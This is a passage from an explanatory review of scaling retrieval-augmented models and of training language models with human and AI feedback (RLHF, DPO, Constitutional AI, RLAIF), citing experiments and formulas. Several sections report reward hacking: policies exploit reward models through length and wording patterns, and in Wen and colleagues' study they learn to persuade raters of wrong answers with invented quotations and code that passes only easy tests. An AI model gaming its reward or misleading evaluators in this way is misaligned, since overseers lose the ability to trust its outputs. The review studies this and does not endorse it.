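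A company's datastore differs from a web crawl because a new contract rarely helps answer a question about an old one, and mostly gives the search another chance to return the wrong document. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) tested 500 fixed questions on a collection of business documents that grew to about 512,000. Beyond roughly 10 million tokens, BM25 keyword search did better than the other methods tested. The company with 3,000 contracts has 45 million tokens, so a bigger and more expensive search system may not be better for its lawyers.

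### Scaling the search model

A developer can also enlarge the model that does the searching. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, trained 35 small embedding models on 5,000 to 320,000 questions paired with relevant passages. The lowest loss each model reached on test questions fitted

$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{100.28}{N^{0.16}\,U^{0.21}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that store the vocabulary, and $U$ is the number of different training pairs. Ten times as many pairs cut the loss by 38 percent, and a model ten times as large cuts it by 31 percent. Bringing the loss down to a tenth would take about 500 times as many of both. For the same training compute, enlarging the model was about 1.46 times as efficient as adding pairs.

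Fu and Zhan found that models with lower loss also gave better search results, but they tested only models from the BERT family, which are tiny by current standards. Larger embedding models do not always help. Shao and colleagues found that an embedding model with 177 million parameters performed as well as newer and larger ones, or better.

Search still has room to improve. Lyu and colleagues retrieved 100 passages per question and used the correct answer to pick the three that helped the model most. With those passages, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 71.2 percent on three sets of exam questions, compared with 63.0 percent for their best practical system and 55.0 percent without retrieval. It also scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 70.1 percent without retrieval. Real systems don't have the correct answers, so this is an upper estimate of what better ranking of the same passages could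 achieve.

### Whether larger models gain less

The law fitted by Singh and colleagues suggests that retrieval helps small models most, but they got the opposite result when they changed the measure. Larger and more heavily pretrained models gained more from retrieval on all six multiple-choice tests where the researchers could fit the law to the share of wrong answers. The reversal appeared as soon as the measure compared the correct answer with the wrong ones.

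Emadi uses invented numbers to show how both can be true. On a question with two possible answers, retrieval raises a small model's probability for the correct one from 35 to 45 percent, and a large model's from 49 to 55 percent. The small model's probability rises by more, but only the large model switches to the right answer, so retrieval helps an employee who asks about a notice period only if they use the large model.

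A model can be too weak to benefit much from retrieval on some tasks. Shao and colleagues found that retrieval hardly helped the Pythia models on MMLU, where they scored close to guessing even with 12 billion parameters. It did help the OLMo models, which had trained on more and better text. On simple factual questions, even the weak models gained a lot, since they only had to copy the answer out of a passage.

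Retrieval usually raises accuracy less in larger models. Lyu and colleagues found that it raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 48.3 to 55.1 percent and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 68.8 to 71.2 percent. Errors fell by 13 percent for the smaller model and 8 percent for the larger. Retrieval made the larger model slightly worse at graduate-level questions in physics, biology and chemistry. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, the gain shrank from 11.9 to 5.5 percentage points as the model grew, though retrieval removed the same proportion of errors.

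Retrieval plausibly improves accuracy more as models become able to use what they retrieve, then less once they know most of the answers themselves. The largest model that Singh and colleagues trained had 3 billion parameters, which may be too small to show the decline. But the studies use different models, tests and search systems, so they can't establish the model size at which retrieval helps most.

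None of these studies tested a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 680 times the training compute of the largest model that Fang and colleagues built. Their curve predicts that a model trained with that much compute would score about 92 percent on MMLU without retrieval, two points below the assumed ceiling, so MMLU could no longer show much gain from retrieval. The studies also measured the shrinking gains on tests of public knowledge, which larger models remember more of, so the gains may not shrink in the same way for private leases.

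### What the comparisons leave out

Emadi, who reviewed this kind of evidence in September 2026, argues that a fair comparison needs more than the training compute. It should cover the cost of a system over its whole life:

$$C_{\text{life}} = C_{\text{build}} + C_{\text{update}} + n\,C_{\text{question}}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions people will ask. For retrieval, building includes embedding and indexing the datastore, updating includes keeping the index current, and each question includes a search and a longer input.

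Embedding takes about $2N_eR$ operations, where $N_e$ is the number of parameters in the embedding model and $R$ is the number of tokens. Shao and colleagues used a small embedding model, so training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text would take about 120 times as much compute as embedding it. Singh and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, and embedding the largest datastore took 24 percent as much compute as pretraining their 3-billion-parameter model. For their 30-million-parameter model, it took almost 12 times as much compute as pretraining.

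A large index also needs a lot of memory. Lyu and colleagues built a datastore of 1.9 billion passages, whose vectors would fill 5.4 terabytes at full precision. Compression shrank the index to 456 gigabytes, which fits on one large server. A 125-gigabyte version lowered the average score by one point.

The search itself needs little computation. Ning and colleagues estimated that searching 22 million documents takes about 7 million operations per question, while even their smallest model needs 1.7 trillion to process the prompt and write an answer. Most of the added computation comes from processing the retrieved text. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, five long chunks could fill the context window. For their 3-billion-parameter model, embedding a million questions and processing the extra text used 2.2 percent as much compute as its largest pretraining run. At that rate, retrieval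 would use more compute than that pretraining run after about 45 million questions.

A rough calculation shows how this changes the result for the largest model that Fang and colleagues trained. Under the Chinchilla rule, 2.88 times the training compute produces a model about 1.7 times as large, which also needs about 1.7 times as much compute per token to run. Suppose a question and its answer total 300 tokens, and retrieval adds ten chunks of 256. The smaller model with retrieval then processes 2,860 tokens, while the larger model without it uses as much compute as the smaller one would on 510. Retrieval saves training compute but uses 5.6 times as much compute per question. If the model also writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the two use about the same amount. Voting multiplies the compute again, because the model has to generate every answer it counts.

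Which option is cheaper therefore depends on how many questions people ask. In an example by Emadi, again with invented numbers, a larger model costs 5,000 units to develop and 0.04 units per question, while an equally good retrieval system costs 1,600 units to develop and 0.09 units per question. The retrieval system is cheaper overall up to 68,000 questions, and the larger model is cheaper beyond that.

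A company that rents a model pays for pretraining only through the price per token, so it may never benefit from a saving in training compute. It has to compare the bills for systems that answer its questions equally well.

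## Learning from human raters: the first large gain and the ceiling after it

Retrieval can give a model the right clause, but it doesn't teach the model what to do with it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions, which produced the InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, and later experiments have mostly kept its main steps.

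### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI began with ordinary fine-tuning. It used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors themselves. After training on about 13,000 of these examples, GPT-3 already responded to prompts as instructions to follow.

The contractors then acted as raters. The model wrote four to nine answers to each prompt, and a rater ranked them from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because ranking nine answers compares 36 pairs. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

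A reward model learns to predict these choices. It is a language model with a new last layer, which outputs one number $r$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ instead of predicting the next token. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater will choose one answer over the other:

$$p(\text{chosen over rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

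If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A lead of one point makes it 73 percent, and a lead of two points 88 percent. This is the Elo formula in other units, with one point of reward worth about 174 Elo points. The training program adjusts the reward model to lower the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

averaged over all the pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the reward model puts the rater's choice two points ahead, and 2.13 if it puts it two points behind.

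Raters often disagree, so the reward model learns from noisy data. OpenAI's raters agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. The reward models correctly predicted 72 percent of the choices made by the raters whose data they were trained on, and 70 percent of those made by other raters.

### Training the policy against the score

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, which is now called the policy. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. This stage needs only prompts because no rater takes part, and OpenAI used about 31,000.

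The reward model is reliable only for answers like those it has seen. If the policy could change without limit, it might end up writing strange text that happens to score well. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

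$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \text{average over answers } y \text{ from } \pi \text{ of } \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Researchers estimate the divergence by sampling many answers from the policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. If the two models are identical, the divergence is zero. If the policy always gives an answer that the starting model gave one time in ten, the divergence is $\ln 10$, about 2.3.

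The policy that best balances reward against the penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5 and an answer about the lease scores one point higher when it warns the employee about a possible amendment, the best policy multiplies the odds of the answer with the warning, relative to the one without, by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The formula also implies that an answer the starting model would almost never write stays rare unless its score is very high. This is one reason to expect RLHF to bring out a model's existing abilities more than it teaches new ones.

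Nobody can calculate this ideal policy directly, because that would mean adding up every possible answer, so developers approach it in small steps. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A further network, the critic, estimates the reward an answer will get. If the actual reward is higher than the estimate, PPO makes the tokens in the answer more likely, and if it is lower, less likely. With $A$ for the difference from the estimate and $\rho$ for the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises

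$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clipping removes any benefit from moving a token's probability in the desired direction by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ in one update. This keeps each step small, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model overall. The developer has to run four models at once: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the critic.

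Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model by solving the formula for the best policy for $r$ and putting the result into the reward model's loss, so that the policy trains directly on the raters' pairs:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

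### A small model that beat GPT-3

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The supervised and reinforcement training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the compute that OpenAI had spent on pretraining GPT-3. If "ten times better" refers to the number of parameters needed for equal quality, this is a gain of more than a hundred. Other measures from the same experiments give much smaller factors:

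| Measure | Result | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters needed to win raters' preference | 1.3 billion beat 175 billion | over 100 |
| Odds of preference, largest InstructGPT against GPT-3 | 85% win rate | 5.7 |
| The same, against GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71% win rate | 2.4 |
| The same, against GPT-3 fine-tuned on the written answers only | 73% win rate | 2.8 |
| Rate of invented information, where the prompt should supply all the facts | fell from 41% to 21% | 2.0 |

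The preference seems solid. Raters who had contributed no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Most of the test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

However, the factor of a hundred applies to a particular mix of tasks. About 57 percent of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where following the request matters a great deal. The raters also had to guess what each customer wanted.

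Much of the gain was elicitation. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions when placed before a prompt. The better of their two attempts cut the odds in InstructGPT's favour from 5.7 to 2.4. Such a prefix changes none of GPT-3's weights, so GPT-3 must already have had the abilities that closed this part of the gap. (The 1.3-billion-parameter model still beat GPT-3 with the prefix.)

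Individual answers support the same conclusion. When OpenAI asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options. But it answered that question on about half of its attempts, so it had the knowledge.

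RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, but some remained. On a test of common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

A gain of this kind is also hard to repeat. A model that responds to a request with more requests improves a great deal when it learns to answer, but it can only learn that once.

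### When the score rises and quality falls

Training a policy for longer with RLHF keeps raising the reward model's score, but the answers eventually get worse, an effect researchers call overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Measuring it with people would have required a huge number of judgements, so the researchers simulated the rater. They used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model in place of human raters and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised a policy against the smaller models.

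They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes $n$ answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Picking from more answers also moves the output away from what the policy would normally write, by a divergence of

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted to each reward model, the true reward followed a simple curve for each method. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

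| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | $d\,(a - b\,d)$ | $d\,(a - b\ln d)$ |
| Slope | $a - 2bd$ | $a - b\ln d - b$ |
| Distance at the peak | $d = \dfrac{a}{2b}$ | $d = e^{a/b-1}$ |
| True reward at the peak | $\dfrac{a^2}{4b}$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which all the gain is gone | $d = \dfrac{a}{b}$ | $d = e^{a/b}$ |

For each method, the whole gain disappears at a fixed multiple of the distance of its own peak, which is 2 for best-of-$n$ and about 2.7 for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

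The problem arises partly because choosing the highest score also selects for the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the score equals the true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, only half of any rise in the score is a rise in quality. That would slow progress but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones. A policy trained on the lawyers' choices might similarly learn to attach a warning about amendments to every answer, even when the lease has never been amended.

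Larger reward models raise the peak in true reward and move it to a larger KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the same $a$ fitted reward models of every size, while $b$ fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. As an illustration, if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20. If a larger reward model lowers $b$ by a tenth, to 0.36, the peak rises 19 percent to 2.13, but the policy has to move to a KL divergence of 35 to reach it.

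For best-of-$n$, reaching a higher peak can require sampling many more answers. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at a divergence of 6.25, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. If $b$ falls to 0.16 and $a$ stays the same, the peak is a quarter higher, but reaching it takes about 47,000 answers.

More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, and both peaked at almost the same distance.

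The KL penalty did not raise the peak. In these experiments it had the same effect as stopping the training earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the settings. A developer can instead collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. If the same $a$ and $b$ hold in every round, dividing the distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds

$$b\,d\ln k$$

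to the final reward. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which must fail at some point as the rounds get shorter.

### More data and larger models

In Gao and colleagues' simulation, another reward model decided what counted as a good answer. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, used standard tests instead. They trained more than 20 models, with policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters and reward models in the same range. Most of their experiments used GLM4-9B, a freely available Chinese model. These are results for its PPO training:

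| Reward model | Answers per prompt during training | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MMLU | Average of five tests | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | | 48.2 | 27.8 | 71.4 | 50.7 | |
| 9 billion parameters | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 3% |
| 9 billion | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 | 5% |
| 32 billion | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 70.4 | 53.5 | 6% |
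| 32 billion | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 69.4 | 53.6 | 6% |

The average also includes tests of programming and school mathematics. With the smaller reward model and four answers per prompt, it rose only from 50.7 to 52.3. A different algorithm gave the best result, 53.9. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from one to four usually brought most of the benefit, and 16 added little. On a test of general helpfulness, 16 answers gave clearly worse results, and the smaller reward model did better than the larger one. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model had fitted noise in the human preferences.

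Larger policies gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 percentage points for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for the 200-billion-parameter one. Some decline is natural, since a larger model has fewer mistakes left to correct. Scores rose quickly early in training and then nearly levelled off, even though the training set contained more than 200,000 prompts and the reward kept climbing.

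These numbers are consistent with the InstructGPT results because the two teams measured different things. OpenAI asked people which answers they preferred, while Hou and colleagues mostly counted correct answers to exam and programming questions. A model can become much more pleasant to use without answering many more of those questions correctly. Hou and colleagues trained the reward model partly on whether answers to mathematics and programming problems were correct, as well as on human preferences. Even so, using it to pick a good answer from several worked better than using it to train the policy to write one. At least part of the ceiling therefore comes from the reinforcement learning rather than the feedback.

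Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) reached the same ceiling with much more data. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they added 5 million prompts to an existing set of 1 million, and overall performance did not improve. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined, much as Gao and colleagues' curves would suggest.

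The reward model scored each answer against a reference answer, with 0.5 meaning equally good. The policy's answers to about 90 percent of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references but scored well because they used certain patterns of wording. The worst cases tended to get the highest scores.

Shen and colleagues remedied this by keeping only the lowest-scoring 10 percent of the new prompts, where the policy had found no easy way to raise its reward. They also trained on programming and mathematics first. For their larger model, with about 150 billion parameters, the overall score from human evaluators rose from 64.4 to 67.6, closing 9 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Keeping 20 or 50 percent of the new prompts gave worse results.

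How long training kept helping depended on the source of the reward. Scores improved for about 2,100 steps on tasks where the reward came from learned preferences alone, and for about 2,800 steps where the reward model could compare an answer with a known solution. On tasks with automatic checks, such as running a program, scores were still improving when training ended.

Shen and colleagues also report that, in their experience, RLHF does about as well as having the fine-tuned model write five answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. By the formula for best-of-$n$, that is a KL divergence of only 0.8. A developer could therefore get similar quality without reinforcement learning, but RLHF is still worthwhile because the trained policy needs to write only one answer per question.

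Newer experiments support the advice to use a larger reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each used to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best results on a test of open-ended answers. The smallest raised the policy's score largely by making its answers longer, and much of the improvement disappeared when the test corrected for style. But the largest model's advantage was only about 3 percent on competition mathematics, and the choice of reward model changed programming results by less than 1 percent.

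A more accurate reward model does not always train a better language model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which used AI models as the raters, found that the reward models that best predicted preferences between existing stories often trained worse story-writing models than less accurate ones did.

### The same result from a tenth of the comparisons

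Usually, raters compare answers from the starting model, and reinforcement learning begins only after they finish. As the model improves, it writes answers that the raters never saw. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) shows that this procedure wastes most of the raters' effort.

Their team at Google DeepMind updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the rater compared two of them. To select the pair, the researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model. Each network estimated which answer the rater would choose, and the system selected the pair on which these estimates varied most. When a prompt asked whether a sentence was positive or negative, for example, comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have been useless. The system instead selected "positive"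 and "Neutral", a pair for which the rater's choice is informative.

Earlier attempts at continuous updating tended to collapse after a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their 9-billion-parameter Gemma model did as well as the usual procedure did with 200,000. The tenfold gain is in the amount of feedback needed, not in the quality of the answers. The result fits Gao and colleagues' prediction that new comparisons during training should help, and suggests the plateaus in earlier work came partly from how developers collected the feedback.

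Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, with a million comparisons achieving as much as a billion under the usual procedure. This figure is much less certain because it depends on extending the curve for the usual procedure to 5,000 times as many comparisons as they tested.

The raters were also simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices made all the comparisons and then judged the final answers. If the policy had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, the results would still have looked like progress.

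### Answers that raters cannot check

A simulated rater is right by definition, but people make mistakes. Let $c$ be the share of a model's answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that raters approve, and $f$ the share of wrong answers they approve. The share of all answers that raters approve is then

$$c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Training for approval can raise this number by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more convincing. A larger reward model can still reward convincing wrong answers, because it only learns to predict the raters' choices more accurately, including their mistakes.

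Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both effects with real people. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens, and another to solve programming problems. The question-answering model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on judgements of such arguments and one on users' general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, to imitate the simple tests that people tended to write.

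The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge answers from before and after RLHF. The readers could consult the story and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Reward during training | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | Wrong answers approved, after RLHF |
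|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | Model trained on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about stories | Model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the rise in approval came from more convincing answers. On the story questions, the models learned to argue more consistently and to support wrong choices with plausible invented quotations or statistics. The programs became harder to read and avoided the mistakes that people look for first. One program passed every test the student wrote but only 27 percent of the full set, compared with 58 percent for the earlier model's program. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they had not become careless.

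Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the story experiment had given the model little chance to learn the right answers. The training program cut each story off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the shortened text. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story.

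Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with complete stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human evaluation. In the programming experiment, the training program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which may also have contributed to those results.

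Wen and colleagues defend the restrictions as realistic, because raters with little time can't check a long text either. That is true of many rating jobs, but the original paper did not mention the restrictions, which make its results poor evidence about RLHF in general. The human measurements still show that training against a reward that cannot detect errors makes the errors harder for people to detect. Wen and colleagues' control experiment supports this, because when they rewarded actual correctness, the model gave more correct answers and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, and they note that it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

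The quality of the feedback therefore depends on what the raters can check. A lawyer who has the Leeds lease and its amendment on screen can reward the answer with the correct notice period. Given only the two answers and three minutes, the lawyer will probably reward the one that cites a clause number, and the model will learn to cite clause numbers whether or not the clauses exist.

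## Replacing human raters with AI raters

A language model can read the whole Leeds lease in seconds, so it might catch an invented clause number that a lawyer with three minutes would miss. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the human raters, so human time no longer limits the amount of feedback. However, the policy can still learn only from what the rater detects.

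### Constitutional AI

Anthropic tried this first, partly to fix a problem with its human feedback. Its raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so its model often answered sensitive questions with "I can't answer that". In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model to explain its objections instead, without human labels for harm. They replaced the labels with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution. One principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

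The researchers started with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it complied with harmful requests. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and prompted it again to rewrite the answer accordingly. The revised answer advised against hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers ran four rounds of criticism and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, using a randomly chosen principle in each round. They then fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones.

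The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. Asking large models for a revision without a criticism first worked about equally well.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model received them as a multiple-choice question with one of the principles. The reward model learned to predict this rater's probability for each answer, such as 70 percent for option A. These soft labels worked much better than recording only which answer the rater preferred. When the rater reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 100 percent and the fine-tuned model learned to give extreme answers, so the researchers limited the labels to between 40 and 60 percent.

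People still supplied much of the feedback. The reward model trained on about 183,000 AI comparisons for harm and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, at the same level of helpfulness. This does not show that the AI rater had better judgement, because it was applying a more recent definition of a good answer. The researchers told the crowdworkers in this final test to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, but the people who had labelled the older training data had no such instruction. Still, an AI rater has the practical advantage that a developer who changes the definition can rewrite a few sentences and run the rater again, whereas human raters would have to start over.

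Too much training led to overoptimisation here as well. The model became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

### Human and AI raters on the same tasks

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison at Google. They trained the smallest PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts, hold helpful conversations and hold harmless ones. For each task, one copy learned from existing human comparisons and another from comparisons made by the largest PaLM 2. People then ranked the answers. The baseline is the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started.

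| Win rate | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful conversation | Helpful conversation, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against the baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The adjustment estimates how often people would prefer each answer if both were equally long. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and people seem to have favored them for their length. For the policy trained with AI feedback, the adjustment lowers the odds that people prefer its summaries to the baseline's from 2.4 to 1.4.

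In a test of harmless conversation, evaluators rated each answer separately and found 64 percent of the baseline's answers harmless, compared with 76 percent after human feedback and 88 percent after AI feedback. The share of harmful answers therefore fell 1.5-fold with human feedback and threefold with AI feedback.

Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, one comparison would cost $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human rater, about eleven times as much. The estimate excludes the cost of training the human raters and setting up the AI one. Lawyers charge far more than the general annotators in the estimate, so the saving on leases could be larger. But cheaper feedback may not lead to a much better model, since the plateau in ByteDance's experiments suggests that adding more feedback doesn't always help much.

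There is also good evidence that AI raters can match human ones, at least on summaries and everyday conversation with a small policy. The evidence that they do better is weaker. It comes from the harmlessness results in both experiments, which compared the AI rater with harmlessness labels from Anthropic's earlier work, so the second result is not fully independent of the first.

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from combining human and AI labels. Policies trained on the mixture beat the baseline 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), newer work treats AI labels as plentiful but biased and uses a small set of good human labels to correct them. A legal department, for example, could have lawyers label a few hundred answers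 and a model label the rest.

### A rater no larger than the policy

A large rater could transfer what it has learned to a small policy, so Lee and colleagues also tried a rater of the same size as the policy. On summaries, the small rater agreed with human choices only 62.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for the largest PaLM 2. Human raters agree with each other on 73 to 77 percent of such comparisons. Yet people preferred the summaries trained with the small rater to the baseline 68 percent of the time, not significantly less than the 71 percent with the large rater. After the adjustment for length, both figures were 59 percent.

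One likely reason such a poor rater could be almost as useful is that a reward model learns from tens of thousands of comparisons. The rater's random errors partly cancel out over that many comparisons, although errors that always favour the same kind of answer do not.

The researchers then removed the reward model altogether. In this variant, called direct RLAIF, the rater scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average score, weighted by the probability $P(i)$ that the rater gives to each number:

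$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

If the rater gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score is 7.4. With the small rater, people preferred summaries from direct scoring to the baseline's 74 percent of the time, and to those from training with a reward model 60 percent of the time. After adjusting for length, these figures are 65 and 56 percent. Because the rater scores each new answer directly, it does not go out of date as a reward model does. But it has to run throughout training, which takes a lot of compute if the rater is large.

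For helpful conversation, the rater and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy still beat the starting policy 66 percent of the time. So a model's judgements can improve its own answers, though the improvement was modest, with odds of 1.9 to 1.

### What AI raters reward by mistake

The order of the answers affects an AI rater's choice. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries twice, swapping the order the second time. The largest PaLM 2 picked the same position both times for 18 percent of the pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest did so for 56 percent, nearly always the second. Averaging the two results removes most of this bias but requires rating every pair twice. If the rater picks the second answer both times, the average is close to 50–50, so training on that pair adds little information but doesn't push the reward model toward either answer.

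Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a rater's bias toward longer ones, because the swap doesn't change their length. The adjusted win rates show that people have this bias too, so a rater that agrees with human choices may still have it.

The way raters are asked for feedback also affects their preferences. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares scoring each answer separately with choosing directly between two answers. The two methods gave conflicting preferences for 60 percent of the pairs, for both human and AI raters. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, better instructions raised the AI rater's agreement with people from 76.1 to 78.0 percent. That small gain was enough for people to prefer the resulting policy's summaries 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after adjusting for length.

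A model may also give higher ratings to text that resembles its own. This is a particular problem when the same model supplies the training data and judges the results, as in the best-known critique of AI feedback.

### Gains from copying a stronger model

Many open models of 2023 were trained first on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's judgements. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the improvement in the second stage came from using GPT-4, the better model, and that the feedback itself added little.

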